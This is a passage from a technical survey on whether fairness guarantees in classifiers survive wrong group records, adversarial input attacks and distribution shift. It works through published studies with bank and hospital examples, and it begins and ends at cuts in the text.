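The 2020 experiments randomly changed the recorded group for 10% to 50% of people. They tested equal opportunity between three racial groups on Adult, and equalized odds between three education levels on 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. As more group records became wrong, a model trained with an ordinary constraint violated it by a growing margin on the true groups. Both robust methods satisfied the constraints on average at every level of group error, but they made more prediction errors, especially the first method. With correct group records, the constraint raised the prediction error rate on Adult only from 14.47%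 to 14.59%, so the loss of accuracy came mostly from uncertainty about the groups.

### An adversary who chooses which records to alter

Deliberate changes can hide a gap with fewer errors than random ones. In the original bank, with 100 men and 100 women, suppose that 25 of the 64 refused women are recorded as men. The recorded approval rates are then 36/75 for women and 60/125 for men, both 48%, so the gap disappears. The same number of random errors would only reduce it from 24 points to 18.

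*Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) assumes an adversary who sees all the data and can change the recorded groups, but nothing else, for a fraction η of the examples. Unlike in the malicious noise model, the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. The paper measures fairness as the lowest group's rate divided by the highest group's, which for positive prediction rates is the disparate impact ratio.

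Let τ be the required ratio and f* the most accurate classifier whose true ratio is at least τ. The learner minimizes the error on the altered data under two constraints, given here without a small allowance for sampling error:

- the ratio between the recorded groups is at least τ × ((1 − η/λ)/(1 + η/λ))²
- in every recorded group, the people who receive a positive prediction make up at least λ − η of all examples

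λ comes from the assumption that, in every true group, the people to whom f* gives a positive prediction make up at least a fraction λ of the whole population. Whether this holds depends on the group's approval rate as well as its size. If a minority is 20% of the population and f* approves half of it, λ can be at most 0.10.

The first constraint is looser than τ so that the adversary cannot rule out f* by making it look slightly unfair. The second excludes classifiers whose ratio is easy to manipulate. Suppose a classifier approves four of the bank's men and no women, so its ratio is 0. The adversary can raise the ratio to 0.96 by recording two of those men as women, which changes 1% of the data. With λ = 0.10 and η = 0.01, the second constraint requires at least 18 approvals in each recorded group, so it excludes this classifier.

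Given enough data and η < λ/2, Celis and colleagues guarantee, up to sampling error, that the learner's error rate is at most 2η above that of f* and its true ratio is at least

τ − 8ητ/(λ − 2η).

For τ = 0.8 and λ = 0.10, an adversary who alters 0.1% of the records can lower the guaranteed ratio to 0.73. If the adversary alters 1%, the formula gives 0, which is no guarantee, although multiplying out the factors in the proof still gives 0.32.

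The lower bounds have nearly the same form as the upper bounds. For common classes of classifiers, including decision trees, no learner can guarantee an error rate less than η above that of f*, so the upper bound of 2η is within a factor of two of the best possible. When τ = 1 and η is small compared with λ, any learner that guarantees a shortfall in the ratio much below η/(10λ) may have an error rate almost 25 percentage points higher than that of f*. The upper and lower bounds on the shortfall both grow with η/λ, but they differ by a factor of at least 80. Without the assumption about λ, no learner can guarantee both a true ratio above one half and an excess error below one half, however few records the adversary alters.

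Celis and colleagues first tested their method on 1,000 synthetic records, where the best classifier was almost perfect and already had the required ratio of 0.80. After an adversary altered the recorded group in 5% of the records, the accuracy of a method designed for random errors fell from 100% to 80%, while their method stayed above 99%. On COMPAS, two adversaries altered the recorded sex of 3.5% of defendants, and the target ratio was 0.9.

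| Method | Ratio: adversary 1 | Accuracy: adversary 1 | Ratio: adversary 2 | Accuracy: adversary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.80 | 67% | 0.80 | 67% |
| Celis and colleagues | 0.92 | 60% | 0.91 | 61% |
| Equalized odds correction after training | 0.87 | 65% | 0.83 | 58% |

The method reached the target against both adversaries but lost a lot of accuracy. For comparison, predicting that nobody will reoffend is right about 55% of the time on these data and gives a ratio of 1.

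### Training without group records

Another approach is to ignore group records altogether. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, minimize the worst average loss over a set of distributions wide enough to include every group above a chosen size. If the smallest group makes up a share q of the population, the set contains every distribution Q that satisfies

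E[(dQ/dP − 1)²] ≤ (1/q − 1)²,

where P is the distribution of the data and dQ/dP is the factor by which Q reweights each example. For q = 0.10 the limit is 81. No group of at least that size can have an average loss above the worst case, whoever its members are. In effect, training ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and gives the others more weight the further they exceed it.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on an autocomplete system for tweets, using crowd workers' ratings and simulating which users would stay. For tweets in African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would keep using the system rose from 0.70 to 0.85.

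Limiting every group's loss does not make selection rates equal. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 10 of the 60 men who would repay and wrongly approves 10 of the 40 who would default. Among women, it wrongly refuses 20 of the 40 who would repay and approves no defaulters. Its decisions are wrong for 20% of each sex, yet it approves 60% of the men and 20% of the women, with true positive rates of 83% and 50%. Even the perfect predictor from the first section, which has zero loss, approves men and women at different rates.

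Hashimoto and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for loans, admissions and criminal justice because the groups it protects may differ from those known to suffer discrimination. They also warn that an adversary can create high-loss examples that look like a minority group. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues later observed this problem with poisoned images.

### Later tests and weaker assumptions

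Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 classifiers on four datasets while varying the errors in recorded sex. The classifiers included both of Wang and colleagues' methods and Hashimoto and colleagues' method. Only one of the three methods designed for wrong group records performed consistently well, along with one of the two that use no group records and two of the seven ordinary fairness methods. The study's fairness measure averages the signed differences between groups in true and false positive rates, so large differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

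Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly flip group records at random, so they are little guide to how methods perform against the adversary of Celis and colleagues. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) changed 20% of the training records on Adult and tested the classifiers on correct records. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of equal true positive rates. For a perfectly fair classifier, this would be about 5%.

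| Training method | Sex: correct | Sex: 20% wrong | Race: correct | Race: 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 76% | 76% | 54% | 54% |
| Covariance constraint | 6% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Dentcheva and Tian | 8% | 13% | 10% | 18% |
| Equal opportunity constraint | 12% | 33% | 16% | 35% |

The covariance constraint limits the covariance between group membership and distance from the decision boundary. This older method has no special protection against wrong records. It may do well here because random errors shrink this covariance but do not create one where none exists, so if the recorded covariance is near zero, the true covariance is too. The method of Dentcheva and Tian, which penalizes differences between the groups' risks of misclassification, had the best overall classification scores.

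Missing group records can do less harm than wrong ones. On CelebA, *FairSplit* reports a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points for ordinary training. Its method reduced the gap to 28.0 when 30% of the group records were missing, but left it at 53.1 when each record had a 30% chance of being flipped. Even with 70% missing, the gap was 46.5. A developer who can tell which group records are doubtful may therefore do better to leave them blank than to guess.

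Wu and colleagues extended Wang and colleagues' first method to AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On the Adult dataset, the largest difference between a group's AUC and the overall AUC was 0.033 when they flipped 10% of the recorded sexes and 0.032 when they flipped 50%. At 50%, the difference was about 0.037 for two fairness methods without the robust constraint. But randomly flipping half the records of a two-valued attribute leaves no information about true sex, so the advantage at that level must come from something else, perhaps the extra regularization in their training method.

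They also removed the need to know the error rate in advance. For photographs, they estimated it by using CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to check whether each face matched its recorded group. The estimate was 2%. Of the five rates tested, from 1% to 5%, 2% also gave the fairest model on the test data.

*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) requires only the overall error rate e of the guessed groups and makes no assumption about who is misclassified. The goal, as in the adjustment by Hu and colleagues, is for average predictions to match average labels in every group. If the model's mean squared error is m, the true mismatch, weighted by the group's share of the population, exceeds the measured one by at most min{e, √(m × e)}. For e = 0.05 and m = 0.10, this bound is 0.05, so in a group that makes up a tenth of the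 population, the average prediction could be off by 50 points more than measured.

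## Can small changes to inputs break fairness, and does adversarial training help?

Wrong labels, features and group records all affect a model through its training data, whereas an input attack slightly alters the inputs to a model that is already trained. For a language model, this can mean changing the wording of a prompt. Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, tested an input attack on a classifier that predicts sex from CelebA photographs. An attack of size 0.1 increased the difference in true positive rates between younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attack of that size can change each pixel by about 25 of the 255 steps in a standard image, so some of the changes may have been visible.

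### Attacks on accuracy and attacks on fairness

Let f(x) be the score between 0 and 1 that a classifier gives to a person with features x, and let δ be the most that an attacker may change any feature. An accuracy attack looks for the permitted change that maximizes the prediction loss, which is high when the score is far from the true label. A fairness attack instead maximizes the difference between the groups' average scores:

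L = |average score of men − average score of women|.

Chai and Wang name this loss after disparate impact, but it is a smooth version of the demographic parity gap.

Both attacks can use projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that alters the input in small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + β × sign(∇L(xₜ))].

Here L is whichever loss the attacker wants to increase. The gradient ∇L shows whether raising a feature would raise or lower L. The attack moves every feature by a step β in the direction that raises L, and the projection Π then keeps every feature within δ of its original value.

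Suppose the bank from the first section approves an applicant when 2 × income − debt is above 0, with both features on a standardized scale. With δ = 0.1, an attack can raise or lower this total by up to 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. An applicant with a total of 0.2 can fall to −0.1 and lose the loan, but one with a total of 0.5 would still be approved. The harm to a group therefore depends on how many of its members are close to the cut-off.

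A fairness attack raises scores in the group with the higher average, here men, and lowers scores in the other group. An accuracy attack lowers the scores of people who would repay and raises the scores of people who would default. The table shows the effects of both attacks on the bank's 200 applicants.

| Applicants | Approved | Refused | Accuracy attack | Fairness attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
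| Men who would repay | 48 true positives | 12 false negatives | Lowers score | Raises score |
| Men who would default | 12 false positives | 28 true negatives | Raises score | Raises score |
| Women who would repay | 30 true positives | 10 false negatives | Lowers score | Lowers score |
| Women who would default | 6 false positives | 54 true negatives | Raises score | Lowers score |

The attacks push decisions in the same direction for 80 people, the men who would default and the women who would repay, and in opposite directions for the other 120. A fairness attack can even lead the bank to correct its mistakes, by approving the 12 men it wrongly refused and refusing the six women it wrongly approved.

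If δ is large enough to change any decision, the fairness attack makes the bank approve every man and no woman. The parity and equalized odds gaps are then both 1, and accuracy is 60%, because the decisions are right for 60 men and 60 women. An accuracy attack of the same strength makes every decision wrong. The bank then approves 40 men and 60 women, but both groups have a true positive rate of 0 and a false positive rate of 1, so the decisions satisfy equalized odds exactly.

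Chai and Wang argue that an attack on parity is also an attack on equalized odds. This is true in the extreme case above, but an attack on equalized odds can leave parity intact. If an attacker made every decision right for women and wrong for men, the equalized odds gap would be 1, yet the bank would approve 40% of each group. Chai and Wang also state that the equalized odds loss is always at least some multiple of the parity loss, but their proof supports this only for a reweighted parity loss. The perfect predictor is a counterexample to the general claim because it satisfies equalized odds but approves 60% of men and 40% of women.

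The fairness attacker needs to know everyone's group and alter many people's inputs. An applicant acting alone would just try to raise their own score. Chai and Wang suggest that an attacker may want to discredit a model or profit from its bias, the same motives that Mehrabi and colleagues gave for poisoning.

### Why resisting one attack may help against the other

Training a model to resist accuracy attacks should directly protect the 80 applicants for whom the two attacks agree. For the other 120, Chai and Wang compare each person with similar people in the other group. Their theorems assume that the score is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes between any two inputs by at most K times the distance between them.

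One theorem shows how robustness to fairness attacks limits the harm from accuracy attacks. Take an approved man and an approved woman who would both repay. An accuracy attack lowers his score, whereas a fairness attack raises it, so training against fairness attacks does not protect him directly. But both attacks lower her score, and if the two people have similar features, smoothness means that their scores respond similarly. The result is

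change in his score under an accuracy attack ≤ change in her score under a fairness attack + √n × βK × (d₁ + … + d_T),

where n is the number of features, T is the number of steps and dₜ is the distance between the two people's features just before step t. The bound holds for every such woman, so the one who gives the lowest value determines it.

The other theorem works in the opposite direction and concerns a man whom the bank wrongly refused. A fairness attack raises his score, which widens the gap. The theorem bounds the difference between the change in his prediction loss and the change for a woman whom the bank also wrongly refused. The bound is the sum of two terms. One grows with K and the distance between the man and the woman, and the other grows with how far an accuracy attack can move her score. Adversarial training against accuracy attacks reduces the second term. Similar bounds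 hold for people who would default.

These bounds can be too loose to be useful. With 100 features, K = 1, ten steps of 0.01 and a constant distance of 0.5 between the two people, the last term of the formula is 0.5, half the range of scores. The proofs also drop the higher-order terms of an approximation, and networks that use the common ReLU unit violate the smoothness assumption because their gradients jump. The theorems give a reason to expect the two kinds of robustness to go together, but experiments are needed to measure how much one helps the other.

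### Fair adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training runs an accuracy attack on each training example and fits the model to the altered version with its correct label. Fair adversarial training adds a fairness constraint:

minimize the average prediction loss on accuracy-attacked examples, subject to L ≤ γ,

where L is a smooth fairness loss and γ is its limit. Chai and Wang also allow methods that adjust the labels before training or the predictions afterwards. Their justification is a simple inequality that needs no smoothness assumption:

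score gap under attack ≤ clean score gap + average change in men's scores + average change in women's scores.

The fairness constraint limits the gap between groups on clean data, and adversarial training is meant to reduce how much an attack can change each group's scores. If the clean gap is 0.05 and an attack can change scores by 0.10 on average in each group, the gap under attack is at most 0.25. A fairness constraint alone could lower this bound only to 0.20, by eliminating the clean gap.

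Chai and Wang tested eight training methods on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and CelebA. Four used normal training, either alone or with one of three fairness methods, and the other four combined the same options with adversarial training. For each dataset, they chose the largest perturbation at which training still converged, from 0.005 on COMPAS to 0.2 on Adult. Under a fairness attack, the fairness gaps rose sharply in all four normally trained models, including the three that used fairness methods. Adversarial training alone made the gaps grow more slowly, and adding a fairness method reduced them further. Training with larger perturbations gave more protection. In the reverse test on Adult, a network trained against fairness attacks also resisted accuracy attacks better than a normally trained one.

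*On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of this work, reaches the same conclusion about both directions. Chai and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that methods for keeping models accurate under attack need only minor adjustments to help keep them fair.

### Some groups are easier to attack

Even when a model is equally accurate for two groups, one may be closer to its decision boundary, the line between positive and negative predictions. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, called this robustness bias. If d is a person's distance from the boundary, the bias against or in favor of group a is

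|P(d > δ | A = a) − P(d > δ | A ≠ a)|,

computed among people whom the model classifies correctly. In their toy example, a classifier makes no errors, but a small perturbation can flip 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other, a bias of 0.40. Another boundary separates the same points equally well, and the perturbation can flip only 30% of either subgroup. Measures that use only clean predictions cannot distinguish these two classifiers.

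The distance from an image to the decision boundary is hard to compute for a neural network, so Nanda and colleagues estimated upper and lower limits. A successful attack gives an upper limit, because the boundary can be no farther away than the altered image. Another method gives a lower limit, a radius within which the prediction cannot change. On four image datasets, they found in almost all cases that some subgroups were less robust than others, including some defined by race or sex. In one example from the face dataset UTKFace, a perturbation changed the predicted age group of a Black woman, but one of the same size did not change that of a white man. Nanda and colleagues consider predicting age from a face a flawed task and used it only as an illustration.

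Training for fairness can also move the decision boundary closer to people's data points. In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran and colleagues (2022) found that several fairness methods made image classifiers easier to attack, which they attributed to this shorter distance. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) adds that giving a small group more influence in training can make that group more vulnerable. These findings are consistent with Chai and Wang's fairness methods failing without adversarial training.

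Whether adversarial training helps small groups may depend on the data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied data in which a misleading feature usually agrees with the label. In bird photographs, for instance, the background may usually match the type of bird, so a model that relies on the background will fail on the few birds photographed elsewhere. For a simplified form of adversarial training, they proved that training on attacks that limit how much any feature can change can reduce reliance on the misleading feature if the correlation is moderate. When the correlation is very strong, the benefit remains only if the genuine feature is easier to learn. Otherwise, the training can increase that reliance. Their experiments agreed with the theory but used only synthetic data.

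### Unequal robustness between classes

Most research that describes adversarial training as unfair compares the classes a model predicts, not demographic groups. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Be Robust or to Be Fair*, found that adversarial training created large differences in accuracy and robustness between classes. These differences appeared even when every class had the same number of examples, and normally trained models did not show them on clean data. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, warned that an average can hide a vulnerable class that an attacker could target. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, found that training with larger perturbations widened the difference between classes in robust accuracy (accuracy under attack).

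Several remedies put more emphasis on classes where the model performs worse. Xu, Liu and colleagues adjusted each class's weight and the size of the perturbation used on it. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024) note in *FAIR-TAT* that this reduced overall accuracy. Their own method trains on attacks that push examples towards the classes the model most often predicts by mistake. They report that it makes accuracy more even across classes while maintaining overall robustness.

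In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) compared 22 image classifiers built to resist attacks. They scored each model by subtracting its confidence in the strongest alternative class from its confidence in the correct class, which gives a lower limit on the change needed to alter a prediction. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and "dog" was the weakest in the other four. Models with higher average scores tended to have a larger gap between their strongest and weakest classes, which Shah and colleagues see as a tension between robustness and fairness.

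Their data also support a more favorable interpretation. One of the lowest-scoring CIFAR-10 models averaged 0.105, with class scores from 0.047 to 0.158, while the highest-scoring model averaged 0.526, with class scores from 0.335 to 0.654. The second model's range was almost three times as wide, but its weakest class scored more than twice as high as the first model's strongest. Relative inequality, measured by a Gini coefficient, was 0.194 in the first model and 0.105 in the second, and it generally fell as average scores rose. The scores also depend on how confident a model is. Two models with similar robust accuracy, 73.7% and 72.9%, had ranges of 0.111 and 0.435.

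A difference in robustness between classes does not imply one between demographic groups. Suppose an attack on the bank's model lowers the true positive rate by 30 points for both sexes but cannot change any decision about people who would default. The class of people who would repay is then much more vulnerable than the class of people who would default. The true positive rates fall from 80% to 50% for men and from 75% to 45% for women, so the equal opportunity gap stays at 0.05. The bank now approves 42% of men and 24% of women, and the parity gap falls from 0.24 to 0.18. Making the classes equally robust would not guarantee a small gap between men and women either, because an attack could still affect one sex more within each class.

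### Robustness within a fairness budget

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, measured how adversarial training affects the gap between men and women on Adult, and the effect of adding a parity constraint. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network without using sex as an input. The attack was designed to reduce accuracy and could change six numerical features, including age, education and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations (about four years for age). The attack used in training was weaker, since its ten steps of 0.01 could change a feature by at most 0.1.

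Their fairness constraint applies to the attacked training examples:

(average score of men − average score of women)² ≤ τ.

At a fairness budget of τ = 0.015, the groups' average scores may differ by at most √0.015, or about 0.12. If the model exceeds the budget, training increases the penalty after each pass through the data. The constraint applies to scores, so the gap in yes-or-no decisions can be larger or smaller than the gap in scores.

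The table gives averages over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else, so random guessing gives 50%. The last four columns show the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy: clean | Balanced accuracy: attacked | Positive predictions: clean | Positive predictions: attacked | True positives: clean | True positives: attacked |
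|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 14.0 |
| Logistic, adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| Logistic, adversarial with τ = 0.015 | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.1 | 9.2 | −3.0 | −2.7 |
| Network, ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Network, adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Network, adversarial with τ = 0.015 | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 | −8.7 | −9.8 |

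The attack widened the parity gap of the ordinary models by about five points. Adversarial training removed 86% to 90% of that increase but hardly changed the gap on clean data. The budget then halved the gap but lowered balanced accuracy under attack by three to five points. The models were no easier to attack with the budget, although Tran and colleagues' results might suggest they would be. The attack reversed 1.9% of the logistic regression's correct predictions with the budget and 2.4% without it. For the network, it reversed 3.0% with the budget and 3.3% without it.

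Rivas and Frank repeated the training with five values of the budget τ and call the results a frontier. As τ fell from 0.025 to 0.005, the logistic regression's parity gap under attack fell from 15.4 to 0.3 points and its balanced accuracy from 70.7% to 59.0%. For the network, the gap fell from 14.8 to 2.9 points and balanced accuracy from 73.1% to 67.0%. At the strictest budget, the logistic regression was less accurate under attack than the ordinary model. The frontier covers only the models they trained, and another method might achieve a better combination of accuracy and parity.

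Tightening the budget from τ = 0.025 to τ = 0.005 also reversed the equal opportunity gap. Under attack, the logistic regression went from correctly identifying high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 9.8 points, to identifying the women more often, by 19.9 points. The network's gap went from 1.8 points in favor of men to 22.5 points in favor of women.

This can happen because parity also depends on how common the positive label is in each group. Let π be the share of positives, with subscripts m for men and w for women. Rivas and Frank write the parity gap, here with its sign, as

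π_m(TPR_m − TPR_w) + (1 − π_m)(FPR_m − FPR_w) + (π_m − π_w)(TPR_w − FPR_w).

In the bank's data, 60% of men and 40% of women would repay. If the bank approves 20% of defaulters of either sex and 80% of the women who would repay, it approves 44% of women. To approve 44% of men as well, it can approve only 60% of the men who would repay. The first term is −0.12, the second is 0 and the third is 0.12, so parity holds exactly even though the approval rate among people who would repay is 20 percentage points lower for men than for women. Rivas and Frank also prove that exact parity is compatible with any equal opportunity gap. For example, if half of each sex would repay, a bank could approve exactly the men who would repay and the women who would default.

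Their exact condition for a reversal is that women's true positive rate rises, relative to men's, by more than men's original lead. On clean data, the budget of 0.015 lowered the logistic regression's true positive rate by 15.8 points for men and raised it by 4.5 for women. Women therefore gained 20.3 points relative to men, more than the men's original lead of 17.3. The condition is arithmetic, so it always fits the data and cannot predict which budget will cause a reversal. That budget varied between runs, and only 18 of the 24 individual series crossed zero.

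Most of the improvement in parity came from giving men fewer positive predictions. For the logistic regression, the men's rate fell by 8.4 points, while the women's rose by only 0.9. Philosophers and lawyers call this leveling down, and narrowing the gap this way does little for the women it is supposed to help.

The study used one dataset and three runs per setting. It did not test ordinary training with the same fairness constraint, so it cannot show whether adversarial training affects the frontier or the reversal. The formula above applies to any classifier, attacked or not, and the same reversal could occur without adversarial training.

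### Where the findings disagree

Most of these results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Chai and Wang measured how much an attack widens the gap between demographic groups, and found that adversarial training reduced the widening. Xu, Liu and colleagues compared classes, and a model can be less robust on cats than on cars without treating women and men differently. Nanda and colleagues showed that groups can be unequally robust, which is a reason to measure each group's robustness but not evidence that adversarial training makes the inequality worse.

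The evidence conflicts on equal opportunity and equalized odds. Rivas and Frank cite a 2021 study by Sooksatra and Rivas in which adversarial training increased a measure of unfairness based on equalized odds on Adult. In Rivas and Frank's own results, adversarial training without a budget also increased the average equal opportunity gap in all four comparisons, by between 0.8 and 5.1 points. With only three runs and standard deviations of four to five points, this is weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. Chai and Wang, by contrast, found that adversarial training reduced the equalized odds gap under attack on Adult.

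The type of attack may be part of the explanation. A fairness attack drives an unprotected model towards an equalized odds gap of 1, so almost any robustness helps. An accuracy attack can shrink the same gap by making the model fail for everyone, which may be why the ordinary network's equal opportunity gap fell from 8.0 to 6.4 points as its accuracy collapsed. The type of attack cannot explain the larger gaps on clean data, where there was no attack. The studies also compared different groups, since Chai and Wang used race on Adult and Rivas and Frank used sex. Running both attacks on the same models, and measuring the gaps by both race and sex, would show which of these differences matters.

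## Which fairness measures survive a change in the population?

Distribution shift can leave one fairness measure intact and break another, and no measure is immune to every kind of shift.

Suppose a hospital's model flags patients for a scan when a blood test shows a high level of some marker. In the training data, half of the women and half of the men have a high level. The model therefore flags 50% of each sex, which satisfies demographic parity. In both sexes, the disease affects 80% of patients with a high level and 20% of those with a low level, so half the patients are ill. The true positive rate is 0.8 and the false positive rate is 0.2 for both sexes, so the model satisfies equalized odds. It also satisfies predictive parity, because 80% of the flagged patients in each sex are ill.

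### The types of shift

The hospital's patients can change in several ways:

- **Change in group proportions**, or demographic shift: P(A) changes, but each group stays as it was. More of the patients are women.
- **Prior shift within groups**: P(Y | A) changes, but P(X | Y, A) does not. The disease becomes more common among women, but the blood tests of ill women look as before, and so do those of healthy women.
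- **Covariate shift**: P(X | A) changes, but P(Y | X, A) does not. More women have a high level, which carries the same risk as before.
- **Concept shift**: P(Y | X, A) changes. A new drug halves the risk for women with a high level without lowering the level.

The table shows how the last three shifts affect 300 women. In the prior shift and the covariate shift, the share of women who are ill rises from 50% to 70%. Nothing changes for men, so the gap between women and men in each measure is the difference from the first column.

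| | Original | Prior shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High level, ill | 120 | 168 | 200 | 60 |
| High level, healthy | 30 | 18 | 50 | 90 |
| Low level, ill | 30 | 42 | 10 | 30 |
| Low level, healthy | 120 | 72 | 40 | 120 |
| Positive prediction rate | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
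| Share of flagged women who are ill | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

After the prior shift, the model flags 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of women. The parity gap is now 0.12, but equalized odds still holds. Under the covariate shift, just as many women are ill, but equalized odds fails, with gaps of 0.15 in true positive rates and 0.36 in false positive rates. Equalized odds also fails under the concept shift, but parity still holds because the model uses only blood levels, which have not changed.

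*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives the general conditions under which fairness gaps stay the same. The parity gap cannot change if the distribution of the model's inputs stays the same within each group, and the equalized odds gap cannot change if that distribution stays the same within each combination of group and label.

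A change in group proportions alone satisfies both conditions, but it does affect measures that compare a group with the whole population, such as the disparity that Roh and colleagues report. If the model flags 62% of women and 50% of men, the largest difference from the overall rate is 6 points when half the patients are women and 10.8 points when 90% are. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* proves a similar result for equal opportunity: as women's share of the ill patients goes from 0 to 1, the overall true positive rate changes by exactly the equal opportunity gap. A change in the proportions of one attribute can also change the makeup of groups defined by another. If the hospital starts to see more elderly women, its female patients will be older on average, even if its age groups are the same as before.

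Some researchers instead describe a shift by the correlation between group and label. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) calls a change in this correlation "dependence shift", for example when P(Y | A) changes but P(A) does not. Suppose a prior shift makes 70% of women and 30% of men ill. With equal numbers of each, half of all patients are still ill, but sex and illness are now correlated, and the parity gap is 0.24. If 70% of both sexes were ill, there would be no correlation and no gap. Equalized odds holds in both cases. However, it fails under the covariate shift in the table, which also creates a correlation between sex and illness, so a change in the correlation is not enough to tell whether equalized odds survives.

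### When only the base rates change

In February 2026, Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out what a prior shift within groups does to a fixed classifier. Let πₐ be the base rate of group a, the share of its members with the positive label. The group's positive prediction rate is

PR(a) = πₐ × TPR(a) + (1 − πₐ) × FPR(a).

TPR and FPR are rates among people with a given label, so they do not depend on how common that label is. Equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps of any size therefore stay exactly the same, as does each group's AUC. PR(a) changes linearly with πₐ, with slope TPR(a) − FPR(a), which is 0.6 in the hospital. The share of positive predictions that are correct, πₐ × TPR(a)/PR(a), changes nonlinearly with πₐ, so predictive parity can also fail.

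Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful classifier can rarely satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift. Unless TPR = FPR in every group, parity survives only if

(change in π₀) × (TPR(0) − FPR(0)) = (change in π₁) × (TPR(1) − FPR(1)).

In the hospital, the men's base rate would have to rise by the same 20 points as the women's. Changing both base rates in the same proportion is not enough in general, although a remark in the paper suggests it is. Suppose a model has a TPR of 0.8 for both sexes and an FPR of 0.2 for men and 0.35 for women. With base rates of 0.4 for men and 0.2 for women, it flags 44% of each. If both base rates double, it flags 68% of men and 53% of women.

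For developers who must maintain parity, Asiaee and Aryan propose a correction that needs the new population's features and group records but not its labels. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each group's new base rate. One way is to solve the formula for PR(a) in reverse. If the model flags 62% of women, their base rate is (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.70.
2. Correct the predicted probabilities. An old probability p becomes w₁p/(w₁p + w₀(1 − p)), where w₁ is the new base rate divided by the old one, and w₀ is the same ratio for the share of negatives. A woman with a high level goes from 0.80 to 0.90, and one with a low level from 0.20 to 0.37.
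3. Choose a cut-off for each group so that the positive prediction rates match, and among the possible common rates pick the one with the lowest estimated error.

On synthetic data in which two groups' base rates changed from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3, the unadapted classifier had a parity gap of 0.106. The correction reduced the gap to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about two points. New cut-offs alone reduced the gap to 0.023, so correcting the probabilities added little. On the Adult dataset, under a moderate shift, the gap fell from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. Asiaee and Aryan created these shifts by changing only the base rates, so the experiments confirm the algebra but don't show that real populations change in this way.

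Restoring parity also worsens equalized odds. On the synthetic data, the equalized odds gap rose from 0.029 to about 0.15. If the hospital brought the share of women flagged from 62% back to 50% by withdrawing flags at random, 36 of the 186 flagged women would lose their scan. Most of those 36 would be ill, and the women's true positive rate would fall from 0.80 to 0.65.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a model's representation, the internal numbers from which it makes its prediction. If the representation has the same distribution in every group, the model satisfies demographic parity, but this property may no longer hold after a prior shift. If the distribution is the same across groups among people with the same label, the model satisfies equalized odds, and the property still holds after a prior shift.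 When base rates differ, a useful model cannot have both properties. In one comparison on the Adult dataset, enforcing the same distribution in every group cut the demographic parity gap from 0.40 to 0.04 but raised the equalized odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40. Enforcing it only among people with the same label cut the equalized odds gap to 0.08 and left a demographic parity gap of 0.17.

All these guarantees for equalized odds require the distribution of features to stay the same among people with the same label and group. Labels such as "ill" often combine mild and severe cases, and a change in that mix can break the requirement. Suppose a model flags 95% of severe cases and 65% of mild ones. If the ill women are evenly split between the two, their true positive rate is 0.80. If a new clinic finds more mild cases, so that only a quarter are severe, the rate falls to 0.725. Parikh and colleagues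 give updated diagnostic criteria as a possible cause of a prior shift, but if the new criteria count milder cases as ill, they also change the mix, and equalized odds may not survive.

### How far can a gap move?

A developer may know roughly how much a population could change without knowing how it will. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derived upper limits for this situation. Suppose a prior shift changes the base rate of group a by at most Bₐ. For two groups,

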